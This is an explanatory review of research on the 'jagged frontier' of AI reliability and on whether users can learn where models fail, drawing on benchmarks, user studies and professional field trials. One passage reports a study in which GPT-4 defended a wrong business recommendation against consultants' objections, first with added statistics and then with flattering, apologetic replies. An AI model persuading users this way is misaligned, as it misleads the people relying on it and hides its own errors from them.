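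How difficult a task is for people still partly predicts whether more recent systems will fail on it. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed. The researchers examined these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause. Someone who gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the puzzles that people can solve would lose its help on some of the puzzles where she needs it most.

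A question's difficulty can help predict one kind of error in an answer but not another. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) covers a challenge in which AI systems answered questions about the European Union's AI Act. Wrong answers became moderately more common as an annotator's difficulty rating rose, but errors in the legal references showed no relation to difficulty (a correlation of about −0.01). A compliance officer who double-checked only the hard questions would catch a good share of the wrong answers, but no more of the wrong references than by checking questions at random.

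Logic problems offer a more promising result. In these problems, a model has to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts, contradicts them or does neither. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b on 763 problems that all had a definite answer. Errors increased with the length of the proof. Universal facts, which are statements about everything instead of about one thing, also predicted errors, even after the researchers controlled for length. Users can see these statements in a problem, so in principle they could learn to watch for them, but a difficulty label based on length would not alert them.

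In nearly all the errors, the model answered that the conclusion could be neither proved nor disproved. The models almost never produced a wrong proof. In every such error that the researchers traced by hand in further tests, the model had called a premise missing when it was in the text. A user could learn to distrust only the answer "it doesn't follow". On this sample, that rule would catch almost every error and flag no correct answers, because every problem had a proof or a disproof. In ordinary use, many things really don't follow, and she would have to check those answers too.

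### Easy questions, asked more than once

Zhou and colleagues looked for areas where models never fail and found few. Two years later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question comes with a photo and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 sets of four, each with an original and three close variants.

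The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% on a lenient measure that requires only one success in several tries. The strict measure counts a family of variants only if the model succeeds consistently across the variants and across repeated tries. On that measure, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

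A rough calculation suggests that the errors cluster in certain families. Suppose that passing a family takes four right answers on each of its four variants, or 16 in all. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors spread at random, would pass only about 61% of families, but the best models passed 86%. Under the same passing rule, all of a typical top model's errors fall in about 19 of the 136 families, where it fails about one try in five.

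This pattern is hard for a user to notice. Even on the questions where the model is weak, it is right four times out of five, so a single test will usually reassure her.

The wrong answers cluster partly by features of the questions that she could see, such as whether there is an image. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. According to the technical report, as cited in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Of the 544 questions, 316 included an image, so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on those as on text-only questions.

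The exam cannot show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. At least one of five models from spring 2026 had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a system with such abilities elsewhere. The researchers deliberately left out unsurprising mistakes and easy questions that every model gets right every time. The exam therefore shows that the best models still make mistakes people would not expect, but not what proportion of their mistakes are of this kind.

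### Scoring agents on predictability

Agents carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, so they have more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that gives one answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks, which involve searching the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service cases. It attempted every task five times.

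If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many tasks therefore fall on neither side of the error boundary, because the same agent sometimes completes them and sometimes fails. If an agent completes a task three times in five, even a user who knows its full record on that task can predict the next attempt correctly only 60% of the time.

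Rabanser and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each task five ways without changing its meaning. Many agents did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, though the latest ones were generally modest improvements on earlier ones. Oddly, most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding. A user can see an error message, but she would hardly expect the choice between "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" to determine whether an agent succeeds.

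In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, a July 2026 study, twelve models each did the same job three times. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed to finish at least one run, a kind of failure that is easy to notice.

To score predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to state its confidence after each task and compared that with the result. Calibration measures whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that an agent is more confident on a task it got right than on one it got wrong. An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Similarly, a doctor's trust in a classifier can match its accuracy without helping her find its mistakes.

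Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service cases but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The findings on discrimination matter more to a user who wants to know which results to check.

Their overall predictability score hides some of this because it can rise with accuracy alone. It uses the Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that succeeds on 95% and always states 95% scores about 0.95. The second agent scores much higher, but neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it failed. The discrimination figures are therefore better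 read on their own.

All three scores measure how well an agent can judge its own work, not how well a person can predict its performance. If an agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures, the user could decide what to check without a mental model of its competence. She would still need one to decide what to delegate, because the agent gives its confidence only after doing the work. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only two sets of tasks and one way of building the agent for each, and that other choices could give quite different results.

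Errors may become harder for users to learn as agents take on longer jobs. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, examines incoherence, which is roughly the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next. Incoherence grew the longer a model reasoned and acted, on every task and frontier model the researchers measured. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all. Users can't plan around errors that come and go the way they can around errors a model makes every time.

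### How much of this a user could learn

The pattern in current models' failures is mostly a matter of different error rates. Users can learn that a model is worse at counting objects in a photo than at answering questions about text, that long proofs are riskier than short ones, and that an agent may fail at a task it completed yesterday. They probably cannot learn a rule with errors on one side and none on the other, like the one Marvin's players found. The condition in that game most like current models had errors both inside and outside the rule, and players' choices there stayed close to chance.

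The value of knowing such rates depends on the stakes. Suppose a model gets 97% of the easy questions right overall but errs twice as often on questions with images, so that its error rate is about 3.8% with images and 1.9% without. By the threshold rule, a user should accept both kinds of answer if the harm from a mistake is less than about 25 times the benefit of a right answer, and neither kind if it is more than about 52 times the benefit. Knowing that images are worse helps her only between those figures. Above them, she has to answer all of these questions herself or find a pattern that better separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

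Finding a sharper one by experience would be slow. If she asks ten such questions a day and checks every answer, she will see about two errors a week. Telling the recurring errors from the bad luck would take her months, and most people do not check every answer.

The tests from 2026 did not measure how well people predict models' failures. Rabanser and colleagues scored agents on the agents' own confidence, and the word-puzzle researchers used human judgements as a measure of difficulty, not as predictions about the model. Vafa and colleagues' survey would work on current models with few changes. For example, participants could see a model count the steaming mugs in one photo, then predict whether it will count them correctly in the next.

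## Experiments on telling users where an AI fails

If it takes users months to learn a model's weak spots from its mistakes, someone who has tested the model could tell them instead. They could tell a doctor that her classifier is 95% accurate, that its training records didn't show whether patients took their medication, or that it errs on young patients with low blood pressure. Only the last directly identifies the patients she should recheck. Researchers have tried giving people each kind of information, and people often made less use of it than they could have.

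### Short warnings at the point of use

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short notes about an AI's weak spots with 225 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant did one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. A third worked without the AI. Another third saw an AI's answer to each item and read that the AI was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same information, plus a warning whenever an item belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong.

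The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another, so its real accuracy was 73%. In the bird task, the weak groups were a pair of similar wrens and a pair of similar woodpeckers. In the review task, they were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each warning gave the AI's accuracy on a weak group, or how often it confused the two classes.

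On the ordinary items in all three tasks, participants who knew only the AI's overall accuracy did better than people working alone, but not significantly better over all 30 items. On the woodpeckers they did worse than people with no AI, because they accepted its wrong labels. The warnings removed this loss. The woodpeckers were the only group of items on which people who saw warnings did significantly better than people who had the same AI without warnings.

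Over all 30 items, participants with warnings were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. On birds they were also more accurate than the AI. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and the AI did not help them, with or without warnings. Participants with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than those who had the AI without warnings in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

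The warnings about reviews did not improve participants' answers on the ten items where the AI was weak, though they could have helped a lot. A review is either real or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks can choose the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. On all ten weak items, reversing the AI's answer would give seven right answers, accepting it would give three, and ignoring it would give five or six, since people working alone were right on 56% of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings did not make clear enough what to do. For the woodpeckers, by contrast, a participant who knew that the AI confused the two species could look at the bird again and see which it was.

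In the review task, the gain over working alone came from the ordinary items, which carried no warning. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that knowing the weak spots made people rely on the AI more elsewhere, which would be sensible because the AI was 95% accurate on items without a warning. But on those items, the difference between people with and without warnings was not significant. The two groups also gave the AI similar ratings for trust and helpfulness.

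### Lessons from chosen examples

Warnings of this kind require software that recognises a weak case when it comes up. If the software can't do this, users have to learn the AI's weak spots beforehand and remember them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach users these weak spots with nine examples. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let a simulated AI answer. The questions covered 11 topics, such as soccer and music, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

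An algorithm chose the examples. It assumes that a person facing a new question recalls any similar example from the lessons and does what worked there, and otherwise follows her old habits. For each practice question, the researchers know whether the person or the AI is likely to do better. The algorithm picks the example whose lesson would prevent the most errors if she applied it to all similar questions. It also sets how similar a question must be for the lesson to apply, so as to exclude questions on which the lesson would be wrong. It then repeats the process to add the next most useful example.

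In each lesson, the participant answered the question or handed it to the AI, then saw the right answer and the AI's. Next she saw two more questions from the edge of the group, one to which the lesson applied and one to which it didn't, along with words typical of the group. Finally, she wrote a rule for when to use the AI. In the test, she answered 15 new questions, seven of which the AI got right. She could see her rules on the screen, but she got no feedback and couldn't see the AI's answers.

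The 50 people who had these lessons scored an average of 58.2 out of 100, with part marks for partly correct answers. Another 50 people had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and they averaged 57.6. The lessons may therefore have made up for not seeing the answers, but the experiment cannot show how much lessons would help people who can also see the answers.

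Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote down the right lessons. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow, or about the wrong feature. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a third group, which studied examples picked by a standard explanation method, only 14 of 50 found the right lessons.

People who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8 and those who did not scored 53.5, but the averages suggest that this gap is not evidence that knowing the error boundary helps. People with the right lessons handed about eight of the 15 questions to the AI, and people with the wrong lessons handed over about nine. The AI got a little over four right for both groups, only slightly better than if they had handed over questions at random. The whole difference in scores came from the questions that participants answered themselves, so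 good readers may have been better both at writing rules and at answering questions. The researchers acknowledge that people often did not follow their own rules.

### Rules written out for the user

Half of the participants could not put the lesson into words, so the next step was to do it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that finds the rules and writes them in plain English. In one task, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with the help of a real image-recognition system. The researchers first had 25 people do the task with and without the system, which showed where people went wrong and when they accepted its answers.

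The software places each photo on a map, with similar photos close together. It then looks for the area where people would gain most by using the AI's answer either more often or less often than they do. It repeats this to find up to ten areas. A language model reads captions of 15 photos from an area and five from elsewhere and writes a description of what sets the area apart. The software then finds the photo outside the area that fits the description best and the photo inside that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. In one case, the first draft described highways at night. After two revisions, it also specified that the road was not busy, which the captions did not mention because they listed only what was in each photo.

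Each lesson starts with a photo from one area. The participant decides whether it shows a traffic light, and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the rule, sees more photos from the area, and learns how accurate people and the AI are there. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong. The researchers also tried showing the rules next to the AI's answer on each new case. They used the same method on multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

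| Who answered, and with what help | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the AI and lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the AI and live advice | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with the AI, lessons and live advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Lessons improved the detection of traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and people who had taken them decided in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Live advice did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. On the exam questions, people with live advice and no lessons took about six seconds longer and scored 5 points lower, although the drop in score was not significant after correction.

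It is less certain that the rules produced the gain on traffic lights. Another group practised with feedback but without written rules, on photos from areas that a different algorithm had chosen, and scored 80.4. The two groups' scores differ by only 2.2 points, which is well within what chance could produce, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain. Mozannar and colleagues, however, stress that the group without rules did not improve significantly, and conclude that familiarity with the task cannot explain the gain.

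Every participant, including those without lessons, had also seen a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on several types of photo, so the experiment tested whether lessons add anything to such a card. People with only the card did slightly worse with the AI than people did alone, perhaps because the card's figures were hard to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights, 62% on photos with one to four, and 86% on photos with none. To use these figures directly, participants would have to know how many lights were in the photo, which is more than the task asked them to find out.

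A careful reader could have inferred from the card that the AI's "no light" answers were probably worth checking. The figures imply that the AI missed the lights in 38% of photos with only a few lights, but saw a light that was not there in only 14% of photos with none. Few people are likely to work that out. The other types of photo on the card, such as those taken in daytime or without cars, would have been easy to recognise. But the AI's accuracy on these was between 75% and 83%, and the card put the average person's at 72%, so users had no reason to overrule the AI on them.

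The exam questions left less room for improvement because people working alone were right only about half the time, and learning that GPT-3.5 is weak in a subject helps only someone who can do better in it. On the satellite images, people were more accurate than the AI and had little to gain from it. On the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, which is when knowing which to believe should help most.

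### Explaining why a system errs

Explaining the cause of a system's errors is an older approach, and its clearest effect is on trust. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. An automated aid also judged whether the soldier was in each slide. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why it might make mistakes kept more of their trust and relied on it more.

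Relying more on an aid helps only if people had been relying on it too little. In an earlier study with the same kind of slides, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 slides, some with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The over-reliance rate was 27% and the under-reliance rate was 13%, and over-reliance was more common at every level of reliability. If the students in the later studies had the same tendency, an explanation that only made them more trusting could have added to their mistakes.

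An explanation can also show users where to look. A student who knows that shadows cause the aid to make mistakes can check the slides with shadows more carefully and accept its answers on the others. Operators who watch several displays could use such knowledge to decide when to check the automated one. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied operators who have to divide their attention while using an automated system whose reliability depends on the context.

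Explaining how a system works may bring neither benefit. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who watched the longer video left more errors in their letters, even though the video taught them how the writing assistant worked. When asked whether the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them, 79% answered correctly, compared with 21% of the group that had only learned how to use it. People who watched the longer video also found the assistant somewhat easier to use.

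If people had ignored the planted mistakes, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have contained one. The actual figure was 15% after the short video and 23% after the long one (p = 0.084). Both groups were therefore checking, and in interviews people said they avoided faulty suggestions or accepted them and corrected the mistake. The difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant when the analysis also accounted for native language (p = 0.073). Researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no difference between the groups.

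Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, which fits the higher trust that Dzindolet and colleagues saw. However, Dzindolet and colleagues explained why errors happened, while Rismani and colleagues explained how the assistant normally worked, which had nothing to do with its errors. Describing how a system works can help when its errors do follow from how it works, or when the description changes what people expect, as with the "black box" that helped people see that an AI was better at one kind of maths problem than another.

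### Confidence shown with each answer

A system can also display its confidence in each answer, so that users need not remember any rule. The display is more useful the better the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI in the assembly-line game is right 80% of the time, and it accurately shows 95% confidence on half of the objects and 65% on the other half. A player who accepts only the 95% answers earns an average of 3 cents on each, or 1.5 cents a round over all objects. Without the display she would earn nothing from the AI. If the AI showed 80% confidence on every object, the figure would be just as accurate but would not help her decide which answers to accept. By the discrimination scores of Rabanser and colleagues, some of the newest agents are closer to this uninformative case than their predecessors were, at least on general assistant tasks.

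Users also need to compare the AI's confidence with their own chance of being right. In the traffic-light experiment, everyone who worked with the AI saw a confidence score with each of its answers, but those who got no lessons did no better than people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment on guessing people's incomes in which accuracy improved when researchers displayed estimates of both the AI's confidence and the participant's. They also discuss a proposal to alter the confidence scores that users see so that they rely on the AI at the right times, and object that this deliberately misleads people about its ability.

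GPT-3.5 sometimes expressed doubt when explaining its exam answers, writing that the question did not give enough information or that no option was clearly right. Mozannar and colleagues think this already showed participants when to try harder, which could be one reason the lessons added nothing. They did not test the idea by removing the explanations, and they note that when GPT-3.5 expressed no doubt, it was unclear whether its explanation made the answer easier to check.

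The writing assistant made errors at random, so only a mark on each doubtful suggestion could have warned users. Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers focus more on showing the quality of each suggestion and less on explaining how the system works. They did not test such a feature, but a simple version would have been a spell-checker that underlined mistakes in the suggestions.

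## Field experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers doing tasks new to them. Professionals know their own work, so they might notice an AI's mistakes sooner. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. They ran the experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, the most capable model then available, and published it in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from this study.

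### Eighteen tasks inside the frontier and one outside

One group of 385 consultants came up with a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such work well from a simple prompt. The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

All the consultants first did a similar assignment without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview, in videos and documents, of how to write good prompts. An honest effort counted towards the annual bonus for all but the worst 5%, and supervisors were told who the best 20% were, but there was no reward for working quickly.

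| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

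On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster. The half who had done worse on the baseline assignment gained more, but the better half gained too. The quality scores came from business students, so the researchers also hired graders with experience in shoe design, who found slightly larger gains. When the design graders rated only the creativity of single shoe ideas, the gains were much smaller: 12% without the overview and 14% with it.

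### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

In the business case, consultants had to tell the chief executive of an invented company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, data and interviews. The researchers deliberately made the task hard for GPT-4, starting from the cases that the firm uses in job interviews and revising the task until people did well on it and GPT-4 needed a lot of guidance.

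The "19% less likely to produce correct solutions" in the abstract is a drop of 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms.

Most consultants with GPT-4 still found the right brand. If everyone who adopted GPT-4's conclusion got the case wrong, and everyone else did as well as the group without AI, then about 16% of consultants adopted the conclusion in the GPT-4 group without the overview, and 29% in the group with it. Those are large shares for professionals on familiar work.

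The overview helped slightly on the shoe tasks and seems to have hurt performance on the case, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups on the case is only suggestive (p between 0.08 and 0.095, depending on the analysis). Consultants who had the overview also spent the least time on the case. People who had learned more about an assistant also let more of its mistakes through in the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues. In both experiments, the extra teaching did not cover where the mistakes would be.

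GPT-4 made the consultants' recommendations more coherent and persuasive even when they were wrong, according to graders who did not know the right brand. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI and scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher with GPT-4, after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds and baseline scores. That puts the wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 at about 7, above the 6.0 average for correct recommendations written without AI. The 5.3 is a rough figure because only 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI. Still, a manager who took good writing as a sign of good analysis would have preferred many of the wrong answers.

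The case therefore fell on both sides of the frontier. GPT-4 was good at writing up a recommendation but bad at finding the right one, and a consultant saw the results of both in the same reply.

Questioning GPT-4 did not help much either, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, which describes a companion study of the same case. The researchers examined the chats of 72 consultants who had tried to check GPT-4's conclusion by asking for clarification or pointing out problems. GPT-4's replies first added statistics that supported the conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, the replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the same conclusion, and later ones used a wider mix of arguments. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. That is also how many had GPT-4 for the business case,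 so probably about three in ten of them challenged it in the chat.

Walsh does not report how many of the 72 ended up with the wrong brand. How GPT-4 replied to doubts when it was right would also matter. If it defended right and wrong answers the same way, a consultant could learn nothing about the error boundary by arguing with it, and would have done better to reread the interviews. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond to doubt differently.

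### What the consultants believed

Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that consultants could not tell what GPT-4 could and could not do well. That may be right, but the researchers measured the consultants' results and did not ask them to predict which tasks GPT-4 would get right. A survey before the experiment asked much more general questions, about how familiar the consultants were with AI tools and how much of their job they thought AI could do.

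The drop in correct answers has several possible causes. Consultants may have expected GPT-4 to handle such a case, which would be a mistaken mental model of its competence. They may have had no particular expectation and found its answer convincing. Or they may have had doubts but not made the effort to check, a problem Dell'Acqua had earlier studied among recruiters. The shorter working times are consistent with all three. A better mental model would help most with the first, while more time or a rule that everyone reads the interviews before opening the chat might be enough for the others.

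The consultants also had little chance to learn where GPT-4 fails. They did the practice case without AI, so within the experiment they never saw GPT-4 attempt a similar case and never found out that it had failed. Players of the assembly-line game needed dozens of rounds with feedback to learn a much simpler boundary.

Another difficulty is that Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the "frontier" by whether AI help makes people's work better or worse, but chose their tasks by whether GPT-4 could do them from a simple prompt. A task can be beyond the AI's ability without being outside the frontier as they define it, because the AI's mistake does no harm if the consultant notices it. The experiment's main finding is that, in this case, the task GPT-4 could not do from a simple prompt was also one on which its help made the work worse.

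There was only one such case, as the researchers acknowledge, and they picked it because GPT-4 failed on it and people did not. On a task like that, relying on the AI's conclusion lowers the score. The result is good evidence that professionals sometimes rely on an AI that is wrong, but it doesn't show how much of a consultant's ordinary work lies outside the frontier. The researchers designed the two kinds of work to be equally complex, and partners at the firm confirmed that the tasks tested relevant skills. But the results do not include participants' ratings of how hard the tasks looked, in general or for an AI, so the claim that the frontier looks jagged to consultants rests mainly on the study's design.

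A stronger test would give each consultant a mix of tasks, with a prediction test before each one, and record when she chose to use GPT-4.

In the first version of the paper, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) also described how the consultants divided the work. They called some consultants "centaurs", who gave parts of a task to the AI and kept others, and some "cyborgs", who worked back and forth with it throughout. Centaurs need to know in advance which parts the AI is good at, while cyborgs can find out as they go, as long as they can recognise a bad answer. The published version leaves these styles to a separate study.

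### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR paid 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

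For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' average forecast implied 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they estimated that it had taken 80 minutes. The actual figure was 119, with a 95% confidence interval from 102 to 139. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, with forecasts of 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

Even on tasks where the developers were allowed to use AI, they could choose not to, so a developer who knew when it would slow her down could have avoided the delay. They probably kept using it partly because they believed it was helping. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it worth a few extra minutes, but they also thought they were saving time.

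Unlike the consultants, the developers seem to have caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of code it wrote. But they lost time checking and rejecting its work. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted the result and did the work himself.

Here, a mental model of AI competence would help before the work starts. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, and trying it with AI takes 30 minutes of prompting and checking, whether or not the result is usable. If a developer tries AI on every task, she saves time overall only if more than 30% of the attempts work. If she knows in advance which attempts will work, she can use AI only for those, saving 70 minutes on each and losing nothing on the rest. She can be good at spotting bad code and still not know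 this in advance.

The developers said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, such as a kind of test they had never written, and the slowdown was in fact larger on tasks they knew well. The evidence for this pattern is moderate, since Becker and colleagues collected familiarity ratings for only half of the tasks. The developers also forecast fairly well how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They seem to have known where AI was more useful but misjudged its average effect. By contrast, participants who predicted ChatGPT's maths answers in Dreyfuss and Raux's study were right about its average performance but wrong about how it varied across questions.

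Sixteen people is a small sample, and projects with more than a million lines of code and strict standards are hard for an AI to work on. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models, and the models the developers used are now far out of date.

### Trials with newer tools

Later studies of professionals have used better AI systems, but they have not repeated the consultant study's design, which included tasks both within and beyond the AI's abilities. Most measure how much time people save or how much more they produce.

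METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they do not trust its results. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

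In METR's (2026) raw estimates, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Some developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Those tasks could have tested whether the developers were right about where AI is strong.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on submitted tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all submitted tasks. So developers may have had some sense of which tasks AI would speed up more. But METR's interval for the new developers alone runs from 15% faster to 9% slower, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

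People's estimates of the overall gain have stayed high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged both claims to be exaggerated.

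The survey cannot show that respondents were as wrong as the developers in 2025. Tools had improved by the time of the survey, and people may use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, which raises their speed more than the value of their work. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, randomly assigned. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compares the two models cleanly, but with only one task it cannot test whether people know which tasks to hand over.

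Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. An experiment like the one with consultants could therefore still find realistic tasks beyond the models' abilities.

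In companies, the person who hands work to an AI may not be the one who checks it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of 300 million work events, including code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but reviews of their code took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Firms' output rose by less than the gains in coding alone would suggest. A programmer who hands an agent a task that it does badly may hardly notice the extra work this causes, because much of it falls on a colleague, and so may have less reason to learn where the agent fails.

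### Do people choose badly when to rely on AI?

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so a meta-analysis might give a more general answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved models like GPT-4.

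Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks, and the results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The consultants' results follow the same split, with gains in designing and marketing shoes and a loss in choosing a brand. The combination gained when people were better than the AI at the start, and lost when the AI was better.

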